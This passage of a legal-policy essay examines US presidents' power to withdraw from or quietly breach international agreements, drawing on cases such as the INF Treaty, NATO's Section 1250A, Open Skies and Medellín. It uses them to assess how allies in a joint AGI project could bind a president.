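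OLC had fewer precedents here than for treaties, but they were more like a joint AGI project, because some involved international organisations that Congress had voted to join. In 1975 President Ford gave notice that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization, which required two years' warning. Some members of Congress opposed the move, but neither house raised the question of whether its approval was needed. President Reagan withdrew the United States from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in the same way at the end of 1984, and in 2017 President Trump gave notice that the country would leave again.

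The opinion has limits that allies could use. OLC stressed that Congress had not restricted withdrawal from NAFTA, and expressly left open whether Congress could have. It also accepted that an approving statute might remain in force after the president left the agreement. Many provisions of the NAFTA statute would have lapsed on withdrawal because Congress had written them to apply only while the agreement was in force. If Congress set up an AGI project by statute and left out such wording, the project's American budget and legal duties might survive the president's withdrawal, at least legally.

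Trump never used the OLC opinion to leave NAFTA, which a new agreement with Canada and Mexico replaced in 2020. OLC published the opinion only in December 2020, more than two years after writing it (Klehm 2020, *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*). Until then, the Canadian and Mexican governments could not read the legal advice behind any threat to withdraw, and allies in an AGI project might be in the same position.

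A sole executive agreement gives allies less protection still, because even Koh accepts that a president may end one alone. But lawyers sometimes disagree about which agreements count as sole executive agreements. Nevitt and Patel describe the Paris Agreement as one, while Koh points out that President Obama joined it against a background of congressional support and concludes that Congress should take part in any exit. An AGI agreement that a president made quickly, relying partly on older statutes, could cause the same dispute.

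Presidents have treated the Paris Agreement as theirs to join and leave, whatever its legal category. Obama joined, Trump left, and Joe Biden rejoined on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) gives 27 January 2026 as the date of departure.

President Trump ended American participation in the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The Obama administration had treated the deal as a political commitment, and it had no withdrawal clause and so no notice period. Trump signed a memorandum the same day ordering the return of sanctions, all of which were back in force by early November. Britain, France and Germany had helped negotiate the deal and were participants in it. Their leaders had spent months trying to keep him in it, but they had no legal means of stopping him and could only issue a joint statement of regret.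 They could also expect little help from Congress, where majorities in both houses had opposed the deal in 2015.

Koh believes that Congress should have taken part even here, because the president was using powers over foreign commerce that Congress had delegated to him. He adds that the exit gave rise to claims under international law. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice under its 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to stop its sanctions from obstructing certain humanitarian trade, and the administration announced the same day that it would end the 1955 treaty too. This did not stop the pending case, but it prevented future disputes from being brought under the treaty. Allies would face the same difficulty if an AGI treaty gave an international court authority over disputes, since a president could leave that treaty.

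| Kind of agreement | Who must agree to leave, in the executive branch's view | Who must agree under Koh's mirror principle |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president | The president, with two thirds of the Senate or both houses of Congress |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, at least where Congress has set no limit | The president and Congress |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president |
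| Political commitment | The president | The president, with Congress taking part if he relied on powers it delegated |

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was a more serious test than a tax or fishing agreement. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1987, and the Senate consented the next year, 93 to 5. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles had been based in Western Europe or aimed at it, so America's allies had as much at stake as the two signatories.

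Under Article XV, either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The side leaving had to give six months' notice and describe the events. Each government judged for itself whether the condition had been met, so a president had to give a reason, but the clause gave no one the power to overrule him.

The United States said it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty because of a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2014 the Obama administration had accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave the treaty. In December his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to comply, and on 2 February 2019 the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended six months later,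 on 2 August, and that month the Pentagon tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned.

On the day it gave notice, the administration also suspended its obligations under the treaty, on the ground that Russia was in serious breach, so it did not regard itself as bound during the notice period. Russia then suspended its own obligations. A president could similarly accuse an ally in a joint AGI project of leaking the model weights, and claim the right to stop complying at once, however long the notice period was. The allies might dispute the accusation, but judging it would take time.

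European governments had no vote because they were not parties to the treaty. Germany's foreign minister called Trump's October announcement regrettable. But by December, NATO's foreign ministers had jointly endorsed the American finding that Russia was violating the treaty, and in February the alliance fully supported the withdrawal. The 60-day deadline gave the allies time to change their position, and the evidence against Russia helped persuade them. They may also have seen little to gain from publicly opposing a decision they could not change.

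Some Democratic senators proposed withholding money for new missiles, but Congress passed no law or resolution against the withdrawal from the INF Treaty. Opposing it would have been awkward, since many members agreed that Russia was cheating. The withdrawal therefore shows that a president can end a major arms treaty alone when he has a plausible complaint and the allies go along with him. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if both the allies and most of the Senate were opposed.

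### The withdrawals of January 2026

Trump used the power on a much larger scale in his second term. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum ordering the government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the United Nations. The list followed a review of American memberships he had ordered eleven months earlier. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration had found the institutions redundant, wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

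*Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a memorandum in the Federal Register, uses an unusual definition of withdrawal. For UN entities, it means "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law", which a president can do without formally leaving them. Jain objects that the memorandum treats very different bodies alike. The Global Counterterrorism Forum, for example, grew out of a 2011 statement by ministers and has no treaty behind it, so there is no withdrawal rule to follow. If allies set up an AGI project this informally, a president could leave it by ceasing to participate.

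The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change was on the same list, although it is an Article II treaty that the Senate approved without opposition in 1992. It allows a party to leave one year after giving written notice. The memorandum's definition left it unclear at first whether the United States would give notice or simply stop participating. Just Security points out that the United States had already skipped important meetings in 2025 and had not submitted a required emissions report.

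The United States gave formal notice seven weeks later, on 27 February 2026, and will cease to be a party on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In early December 2026 the country was therefore still legally a member of a convention whose work it had largely abandoned. The year's notice gives other governments time to prepare and Congress time to object, but it has not kept the United States involved.

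Nobody had sued over the decision to withdraw when *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026) appeared in January. Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* reported that legal experts expected public interest or environmental groups to sue. No such lawsuit seems to have attracted attention by early December, though a minor one could have gone unnoticed. Nevitt and Patel thought in February that the withdrawal was probably a fait accompli, given past practice, Congress's inaction and judges' reluctance to intervene.

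The withdrawal has also come up in the administration's lawsuit against New York over a state law that makes energy producers pay for damage from greenhouse gas emissions. E&E News' *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law* reports that New York thinks the withdrawal weakens the federal case, because the government can no longer claim that the state is interfering with a foreign policy of reducing emissions. The Justice Department argues that the withdrawal strengthens its case. Neither side is asking the court to decide whether Trump had the power to withdraw.

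A later president could probably reverse the withdrawal. The convention lets a country rejoin 90 days after it submits the paperwork, and Just Security argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so no new vote would be needed. But Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told E&E News, in *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that no court has decided whether withdrawal cancelled that consent. Easy re-entry would do little to reassure allies in an AGI project, because a president who left to keep AGI for himself might make sure that no successor could rejoin.

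Trump gave up little by leaving these bodies. Most are little known to American voters, and none controls anything he needed to stay in power or run the economy. The withdrawals are good evidence that a president meets few legal obstacles when Congress does nothing, but not of what he would do if leaving meant losing something he valued. The withdrawals have continued. Trump said in January that the review of memberships was still going on, and on 28 September the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000 (环球网, *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会*, 2026).

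## Whether Congress can forbid withdrawal

Presidents have usually been able to leave treaties because Congress did nothing to stop them. In December 2023 Congress acted in advance to protect the NATO treaty, using its annual defence policy act to forbid any president to leave the alliance without congressional approval. *Congress approves bill barring presidents from unilaterally exiting NATO*, from Senator Tim Kaine's office, says that Kaine, a Democrat, and the Republican senator Marco Rubio had pressed for the measure amid concern that Donald Trump might try to leave NATO if he returned to office. Rubio is now secretary of state, the official a president would normally ask to send a notice of withdrawal.

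The Congressional Research Service, in *The North Atlantic Treaty*, describes this as the first and so far only statute to bar presidents from withdrawing from a treaty on their own. Allies who wanted Congress to hold a president to a joint AGI project would probably start from the statute's wording.

### What Section 1250A requires

Section 1250A of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2024 forbids a president to "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from NATO's founding treaty unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it.

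Suspending a treaty means pausing compliance, while the other three verbs refer to leaving for good. Congress had a practical reason to cover both, because when the Trump administration gave notice in 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, it suspended its obligations the same day. A president who suspended US obligations to NATO in this way would violate Section 1250A even if he never completed the exit.

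A president could get an act of Congress much more easily than the consent of two thirds of the Senate. If all 100 senators voted, 34 could refuse consent. An act needs only a majority in each house, plus enough senators to overcome a filibuster while the Senate keeps that rule. A president who wanted to leave would sign it. If his party controlled Congress and agreed with him, he could lawfully take the country out of NATO.

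The law also forbids the government to spend appropriated money on an unapproved withdrawal. This is a weak barrier by itself, because sending a diplomatic note costs almost nothing. But it may worry the officials who would prepare the note, since federal employees who knowingly spend money without authority can face criminal penalties.

Finally, the president must consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses about any move to leave, and must tell them of a decision as soon as possible and at least 180 days before acting on it. The North Atlantic Treaty separately requires a year's notice, which a departing member gives to the US government as keeper of the treaty. If "acting" means giving that notice, a president who obeyed both rules would need about 18 months to withdraw.

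### The Open Skies precedent

Trump had already disregarded a milder law of this kind. The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, allows its members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. It had 34 members in 2020, including the United States, and any could leave on six months' notice. In December 2019 Congress required the secretaries of state and defence to notify four committees at least 120 days before the United States gave that notice. They also had to confirm that leaving was in the interests of national security and that they had consulted the other members.

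When Trump signed the law, he said he would follow this provision only as far as was feasible and consistent with his exclusive powers. On 22 May 2020 the two secretaries told Congress that the United States was leaving, and the administration notified the other members the same day. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) records that the secretaries made both required confirmations. The only requirement they refused to meet was the waiting period, because the president had decided that waiting would harm national security.

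The missing 120 days affected who would be president when the withdrawal took effect. The administration gave six months' notice in May, so the United States left in November 2020. If it had waited, it would have given notice around 19 September and the United States would have left the following March, two months after Joe Biden took office. Biden could then have kept the country in the treaty, because a government can normally take back a notice before it takes effect, as Abraham Lincoln did with his notice to Britain about the Great Lakes.

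Some members of Congress protested, and one bill included a statement that the withdrawal had broken federal law. Congress did not enact the statement or take any other formal action, according to the Congressional Research Service. Few members had much reason to defend this treaty. In 1993, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had expected only marginal benefits from it, and American officers complained that Russia learned more from the flights than the United States did. Congress would have more at stake in NATO, or in a project that controlled AGI.

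### The argument for exclusive presidential power

OLC advised the White House in May 2020 that it could ignore the waiting period, but OLC did not finish its written opinion until 22 September, three days after the period would have ended. Government lawyers had long maintained that a president may leave a treaty when Congress has set no limits. OLC now claimed publicly that Congress has no power to set such limits.

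OLC had taken that view privately for decades. In 1979, some senators wanted to approve the SALT II arms control treaty on condition that a president could end it only with the Senate's consent. OLC told the secretary of state that such a condition would be unconstitutional, even if both houses passed it as a statute. Allies in an AGI project could therefore expect the same objection whether Congress banned withdrawal by statute or the Senate attached the ban to a treaty.

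The argument that Congress cannot forbid withdrawal begins with the president's role in foreign affairs. The Constitution gives him the executive power, and he alone negotiates treaties and speaks for the country to other governments. Even after the Senate consents to a treaty, he can decide not to ratify it. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that a withdrawal clause gives the United States a right, and that using it is part of carrying out the treaty, which is the president's job. Withdrawal requires notifying other governments, so a law that delays it also controls what the president can tell them and when.

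OLC relies on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*. Congress had passed a law allowing Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to do this for Menachem Zivotofsky because presidents had taken no position on which country the city belonged to. The Court held that the president alone has the power to recognise foreign states and that Congress could not make him contradict himself in an official document. OLC thinks the country has the same need to "speak with one voice" when it leaves a treaty.

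OLC accepts that Congress has powers over war, foreign trade, immigration and foreign aid, and that it may affect foreign relations when it uses them. It objected to the Open Skies law partly because Congress had used none of these powers. The law only regulated when officials could tell other governments about a decision the president had made.

Finally, OLC found no historical case of Congress keeping a treaty in force by overruling a president who wanted to end it. It admits that the record is mixed on whether Congress can order a president to leave a treaty. Chester Arthur obeyed such an order in 1883, and Woodrow Wilson obeyed one in 1915 but refused another in 1920.

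### Replies to OLC

The weakest step in this argument is inferring the power to make a decision from the power to announce it. Scholars generally agree that only the president can give notice to another government, but Congress could still have a say in whether he gives it. In 1846, after Congress authorised an end to the Oregon agreement with Britain, Secretary of State James Buchanan wrote that the president had a duty "to conform" to its will. OLC replies that the resolution had expressly left the decision to President Polk.

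The historical argument is also weak. OLC noted that no act of Congress had kept a treaty in force over a president's opposition, a point it took from the appeals court in *Goldwater v. Carter*, whose judgment the Supreme Court vacated. But OLC knew of no earlier law that had tried to do so. If a lack of precedent counts against Congress, it should also count against the president, because the executive branch does not seem to have publicly claimed exclusive power over withdrawal before 2020. Congress rejected that claim within about three years by passing Section 1250A.

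*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* gives OLC less support than the office claims. The government had asked the Supreme Court to hold that the president has broad, exclusive power over diplomacy. The justices declined, writing that the president is "not free from the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" in foreign affairs. Recognising governments also differs from making treaties, because the Constitution gives the Senate an explicit part in treaties but gives Congress none in recognition.

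The replies seem stronger to the extent that history matters. Presidents left treaties for a century while Congress was silent, which is good evidence that they may do so, but little evidence about whether they may leave when Congress has forbidden it. Even so, OLC had not withdrawn its opinion by February 2026, so a president who wanted to leave NATO could get official advice, without asking a judge, that Section 1250A was void.

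### Whether a court would hear the case

Someone would then have to sue. The government would probably first argue that the dispute was a political question, as four justices concluded in *Goldwater*. It could point out that the NATO treaty, like the Taiwan treaty in that case, is a promise to defend other countries by force.

The other side would have a good answer in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), an earlier round of the passport case. Two lower courts had dismissed the claim as a political question, but the Supreme Court voted eight to one to send it back. The family wanted judges to enforce a right in a statute, not to choose a policy on Jerusalem. To do that, the judges had to decide whether the statute was constitutional, which the Court called "a familiar judicial exercise". A lawsuit under Section 1250A would raise the same kind of issue. It would also involve a formal act of Congress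 opposing the president, which Justice Powell found missing in *Goldwater*.

Judges might find withdrawal from an AGI treaty easier to rule on than withdrawal from NATO if the AGI treaty contained no promise of military defence. But a judge who wanted to avoid confronting the president could still cite the lower courts' earlier dismissals.

Standing is probably the harder obstacle. Individual members of Congress have trouble showing an injury of their own because of *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). Six members had sued over a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they complained that Congress as a whole had lost power, a loss every member shared. In contrast, a member whom the House unlawfully refused to seat could sue over his lost salary.

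Legislators may still have standing in the narrow case where someone has completely nullified their votes, and the Court has suggested that this is easier to show when a chamber has authorised the suit. Section 1250A suits this argument well because it gives the Senate a vote on leaving NATO, and a president who left without asking would deprive the Senate of that vote. If the Senate authorised a lawsuit, it would be suing over its own loss, which no individual senator can do.

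The Senate anticipated this problem. Its version of the law included a procedure for either chamber to authorise a suit, but negotiators from the two houses dropped it from the final text. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never expressly required such authorisation, so a chamber might still be able to sue without the procedure. But the government could use the omission to challenge the suit, and the chamber would have to work out a procedure during the crisis.

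Private plaintiffs could try to rely on other laws. Many federal statutes refer to NATO, including ones that simplify purchases from companies in member countries, relax some export controls and provide visas for NATO officials. These statutes would remain law if the president withdrew the US from NATO, but their effect could become uncertain. A contractor that lost business as a result might have standing, because the Supreme Court has held that violating a right created by statute can count as an injury. In 2021, however, the Court ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that a plaintiff must also have suffered real harm.

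### How a court would decide it

A court that reached the merits would probably apply a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. Under this test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action. If Congress has been silent, he is in a "zone of twilight", where practical circumstances may decide the case. His power is lowest when Congress has forbidden the action, and he can then win only if the Constitution gives him alone the power to take it.

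Carter acted in the zone of twilight when he ended the treaty with Taiwan, because Congress had neither authorized nor forbidden it. A president who left NATO in violation of Section 1250A would be acting where presidential power is weakest, and would have to persuade the court that, as OLC argued, the president alone has the power to withdraw. Presidents rarely win in that position, and the 2015 passport decision appears to have been the first time the Supreme Court upheld a president's action against an express prohibition by Congress.

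But the Court has since taken a broad view of the president's exclusive powers. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which concerned whether a former president could be prosecuted for his official acts, the Court included dismissing executive officers whom the president had appointed among the powers that Congress can't restrict. A court that accepted the government's old comparison between leaving a treaty and dismissing an official might strike down Section 1250A.

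The two sides would also disagree about what history to count. Opponents of the president would cite the many laws by which Congress has regulated US participation in treaties, as well as the 19th-century practice of Congress and the president sharing the decision to withdraw. The government would count only cases in which Congress had directly defied a president's decision to leave. The Supreme Court was similarly strict in the passport case, where it treated presidents' earlier consultations with Congress as a courtesy. The Congressional Research Service does not predict a winner, and there is too little precedent to do so confidently.

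Even if a lawsuit against withdrawal clearly succeeded, the judge could declare that the United States was still a member of NATO but might be unable to make the president defend an ally. Whatever the courts did, Congress could hold hearings, withhold money, reject nominees or impeach the president. It could also put some of the substance of a lost treaty into domestic law. After Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, under which the United States still makes arms available to the island.

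### The NATO dispute of 2026

*Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) begins with an imagined 2026 crisis in which a president complains that NATO partners are taking advantage of the United States. The real dispute that year began with the American and Israeli war against Iran. Trump wanted NATO members to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route that Iran had blocked, and they declined.

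On 1 April 2026 Trump told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO. Many people speculated that he would announce a withdrawal in a televised address that night (Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026)), but he did not. The next day Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, said that Congress would "not allow" the United States to leave (Military Times' *Bipartisan group of senators vow to keep US in NATO* (2026)). A week later they and eight colleagues, including three more Republicans, issued a statement that pointed to the need for Senate approval (Anews' *Bipartisan group of US senators reaffirms support for NATO* (2026)).

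Military Times reported flatly that Trump could not withdraw alone, while Arab News reported that experts were unsure. The experts' doubt is better founded, since no court has ruled on Section 1250A and OLC's opinion suggests that the president can withdraw alone.

Trump gave no notice of withdrawal that spring, but Section 1250A was not the only likely reason. He may have wanted only to frighten the allies, and leaving would have had other drawbacks. The law still gave senators of both parties a specific rule to defend, and it meant that leaving would have started a constitutional fight as well as a diplomatic one. It could not stop him from making threats, which did some damage themselves. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that a country which creates "daily doubt" about its commitment to an alliance hollows it out.

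Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act on 24 September. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that the act would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering a withdrawal. He would have to explain his legal basis, his reasons and the likely consequences. Mondo's *"Zakon o NATO štitu" stupa na snagu* adds that a formal report would be due within 48 hours of any step towards leaving. Any such step would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

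Section 1250A already requires Congress's approval, so the bill's main additions are deadlines and faster procedures in Congress and the courts. The 72-hour rule would be hard to enforce, because outsiders may not know when a president starts to consider leaving. Faster court review would help only a plaintiff who had standing. The bill could do more to strengthen Congress's constitutional argument, because it treats withdrawal as a decision about war. OLC had objected that the Open Skies law did not draw on any of Congress's own powers, which include the power to declare war.

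Administration officials told Raufoglu in early October that they had "no plans" to abandon NATO allies. By November, European diplomats were more worried that Trump would withdraw troops while staying in the alliance. IBTimes UK's *NATO Fears Trump Could Turn Against European Allies if Republicans Lose Congress* quotes Montenegro's defence minister as saying that the US had not left, despite long-standing predictions that it would. Yeni Şafak's *NATO allies fear Trump pressure on alliance after potential midterm defeat* reports the White House's reply that Trump had "done more for NATO than anyone else". So no president openly defied Section 1250A during this serious dispute, and no court tested it.

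### A statute for a joint AGI project

Congress could write a similar ban for an AGI project, in the statute approving the project or in a separate law. The ban should cover suspension as well as withdrawal, since a president might need only a few weeks free of the rules to copy the model weights or begin a forbidden training run. With the ban in place, a president who withdrew without Congress would be in the weakest position under Jackson's test and could no longer rely on the *Restatement*.

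Congress could strengthen a ban on withdrawal by basing it on powers the Constitution plainly gives Congress. These include authority over foreign trade, public spending and federal property, and an AGI project would involve all three. The property would include the United States' 52% stake if governments adopted Forethought's plan. A ban in a law on these subjects would be harder to dismiss as interference in diplomacy. OLC would probably still object, because it claimed in a 1988 memorandum that the president has exclusive power to end "other international agreements" as well as treaties.

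Congress might gain more by making some rules that would still apply if a president withdrew from the agreement. It could forbid any American company or agency to train a model above the project's limit without the project's permission. The president would still control the Justice Department, which enforces federal law, so the rule would be much stronger if private parties could also enforce it in court.

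Any exceptions to a ban on withdrawal would need careful drafting. Panetta's earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *NATO Edge Act* (2025), would make withdrawal depend on allied behaviour as well as a vote. It seems to allow an approved exit only if members that spend less than 2% of their national income on defence have refused to commit to that level, though the wording is hard to follow. Congress might want to let the United States leave an AGI project quickly if an ally stole the weights. Congress should itself decide whether a theft had occurred, because a president with that power could escape the ban by accusing an ally.

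#### Who could sue

The NATO Edge Act would also add the authority to go to court that negotiators left out of Section 1250A. The Senate or the House could pass a resolution authorising its lawyers to start or join a case against an unlawful withdrawal, alone or with the other chamber. An AGI statute could use almost the same words. This would settle who may act for each chamber and provide the authorisation that was missing in *Raines*.

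But a chamber would still have to vote to sue, so there would be no suit if the president's party controlled both houses and stayed loyal. Congress could require a prompt vote so that leaders could not shelve the resolution, but it could not force a majority to support it.

A suit by the House alone might also fail. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let one house of Virginia's legislature defend the state's electoral districts by itself, partly because the power to draw them belonged to the whole legislature. Section 1250A gives the Senate a separate vote on withdrawal, while the House has a say only through an act of Congress. An AGI statute that required the separate consent of each chamber would give the House its own vote to defend, though the Court has not said whether that would be enough to let it sue.

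Investors and contractors could sue without waiting for a vote in Congress. Suppose the statute promised companies with shares in the project a continuing right to its profits and to use its models. If the president withdrew, those companies would suffer a loss measurable in dollars, which a judge could hardly dismiss as an injury that everyone shared.

The statute would have to specify what investors could win in court. If they could win only money, the government might pay them and withdraw, and a president who expected to control AGI might think this cheap. To protect the allies, the law should let investors ask a judge to set the withdrawal aside and to block it while the case continued. Investors might not want to use this right, since a company that depended on government contracts could accept a generous settlement. It would therefore be safer to give the right to many firms, including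 small ones.

A quick ruling would matter more here than in a withdrawal from NATO, where a year's notice gives judges time to decide. The three courts in *Goldwater* ruled within about two months of one another, which is quick for a constitutional case but far too slow to stop someone from copying a model. The statute could send cases straight to a panel of judges and require an early decision, but the allies would still depend on the president obeying the order.

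Getting into court could also backfire. The Zivotofsky family won the right to be heard in 2012 but lost the case in 2015, when the Supreme Court granted presidents an exclusive power it had never clearly recognised before. A lawsuit over an AGI project could end with a ruling that no statute can keep a president in a treaty. That would invalidate both Section 1250A and the AGI law, and the allies would have to rely on whatever they had put into the agreement itself or kept on their own territory.

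## Breaking an agreement without leaving it

A president who no longer wanted to be bound by an AGI agreement might find it easier to break it than to withdraw from it. Withdrawal would start a notice period, alert Congress and violate any statute modelled on Section 1250A, while a president could breach the agreement without announcing it.

The simplest method is to stop paying. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, but the intended recipients may be unable to enforce it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration hold back about $4 billion in foreign aid that was due to expire within days. The order was provisional, but the majority thought the act probably prevented aid groups from suing. A president could withhold the American contribution to an AGI project in the same way, though this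 would hurt him too unless he had another source of models.

The president could also withhold information. He controls access to classified material, so he could order officials to classify a new model's test results and keep them from allied staff, who might not know that anything had been withheld. If the allies found out and voted against deploying the model, he could tell the American staff to deploy it anyway.

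The most serious breach would be a takeover of the data centres on American soil. A 1945 statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act, protects the property of qualifying international organisations from search and confiscation, but it also lets the president withdraw that protection by executive order. Allies would therefore want both the treaty and a separate statute to protect the project's premises, though soldiers could still occupy the buildings. Unless the allies could shut down the computers remotely, they would have to rely on a court or on pressure from abroad.

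### What US courts would enforce

Treaties are part of US law, but judges can directly apply only some of them, which are called self-executing. The others bind the United States in its dealings with other countries, but a US court cannot enforce them against the president unless Congress passes a statute to implement them.

The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him of his right to contact his consulate. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that American courts must review the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told the state courts to carry out the ruling. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three.

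Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments. Chief Justice Roberts read this as a promise about what governments would do later, not an instruction to judges. He added that the Charter's remedy for noncompliance is an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. In his view, making ICJ judgments automatically enforceable in American courts would take away the option not to comply, which the veto preserves. Bush could not turn such a treaty into domestic law himself, because that is Congress's job. Congress did not pass a statute, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

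Bush wanted to obey the ICJ, so the case did not test whether a court would stop a president from breaking a treaty. But its reasoning is bad for allies. If members of an AGI project simply undertook to comply with the board's decisions, an American judge could conclude that they had made only a political promise. To avoid this, the treaty would have to provide for enforcement in national courts, and Congress would have to write the most important duties into a statute. Congress could later repeal that statute, and the treaty would not prevent it, because in US law a newer statute overrides an older treaty.

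Allied governments have had little success suing in American courts themselves. In March 1999 Germany asked the Supreme Court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, hours after the ICJ told the United States to prevent the execution. The justices declined because they doubted that the treaty on consular rights let a foreign government sue, and because the United States did not appear to have waived its immunity. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. Germany's late filing also counted against it, but a government trying to stop a president from copying the model weights might likewise have only hours.

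A treaty can be more useful as a defence. In 1987 Congress banned offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the Reagan administration sued to close its mission to the UN in New York. A federal judge refused to order the closure. The United States had agreed in 1947 to let the UN's invited missions operate, and he found no clear sign that Congress meant to override that agreement. The government did not appeal. The judge could protect the mission because the administration had asked him for an order, and a president who sent troops into a data centre would be unlikely to ask for one.

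### Remedies outside the United States

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one member commits a serious enough breach, the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender or for everyone. A member that the breach particularly harms can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender on its own. Allies could then stop sending money and engineers. But suspension would also release the United States from its promises to them, which a president who already had the weights might welcome.

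Allies could instead keep the AGI treaty in force and suspend some other duty they owed to the United States, perhaps under a trade agreement. International lawyers call this a countermeasure. It must be proportionate and must not involve force, and its purpose must be to make the offender comply. It could give the allies leverage outside the project, though each government would have to decide whether it could withstand a dispute with the United States.

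They could also write arbitration into the treaty. The trade agreement that replaced NAFTA has such a procedure, and in December 2022 a panel ruled for Mexico and Canada in a dispute with the United States over how to count the North American share of a car's parts. Two years later the United States had not adopted the panel's method, and neither Mexico nor Canada had retaliated, although the agreement allowed them to.

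A government can also disable a tribunal. Members of the World Trade Organization choose its appeal judges by consensus, so the United States was able to block appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals. A government that loses a trade case can now appeal to a body that cannot sit, which leaves the case unresolved. An AGI treaty could guard against this by letting an outsider appoint arbitrators whenever a member refused to.

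Nicaragua took the United States to the ICJ in April 1984. The Reagan administration was supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped mine the country's harbours. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the administration declared that the United States no longer accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes with Central American states. The ICJ held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised in 1946 and went ahead with the case. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, and that October gave notice that it would end its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

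In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law and must stop its violations and pay compensation. The United States did neither, and in October Congress approved another $100 million for the contras. Nicaragua then asked the Security Council to call for full compliance with the judgment. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour and Britain, France and Thailand abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

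American citizens living in Nicaragua also sued in Washington to make the US government obey the judgment. An appeals court dismissed their case in 1988, partly because Congress had chosen to fund the contras after the judgment. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted good relations with the United States, dropped its claim for compensation.

Nicaragua was a small adversary with almost nothing the United States needed, so allies with essential chip-making equipment would have more leverage. But the abstentions suggest that close allies may not want to confront Washington in public even when a court has ruled against it. Britain and France can use their own vetoes to block resolutions but not to pass them. The ICJ also needs a government's consent to hear a case. The United States has ended several commitments that gave this consent, including the 1955 treaty with Iran, so an AGI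 treaty would need its own clause accepting the court's authority.

### The Quebec Agreement

The closest precedent for an allied veto over a new American technology comes from the Manhattan Project. Belfield describes Britain and Canada as having no part in the project's decisions, but on paper Britain had a veto over the most important one, whether to use the atomic bomb. The Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed on 19 August 1943, barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against anyone else, or telling anyone else about it, without each other's consent.

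Britain negotiated from a weak position. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, recounts that in 1941 British scientists were ahead, and their government showed no enthusiasm for Roosevelt's proposed joint project. A year later Britain could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium, while the American programme had grown enormously. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted to tell the British as little as possible. The Quebec Agreement restored some cooperation, but Churchill had to let the American president set the terms for any postwar commercial benefits.

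The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), as reproduced by Atomic Archive, also created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. The committee was to agree on the programme of work, share out scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. Scientists working on the same research would exchange information fully. The committee would approve arrangements case by case for sharing information on the design and running of large plants, the knowledge Britain would most need after the war. The agreement had no voting rule, end date, withdrawal clause or penalty for breach.

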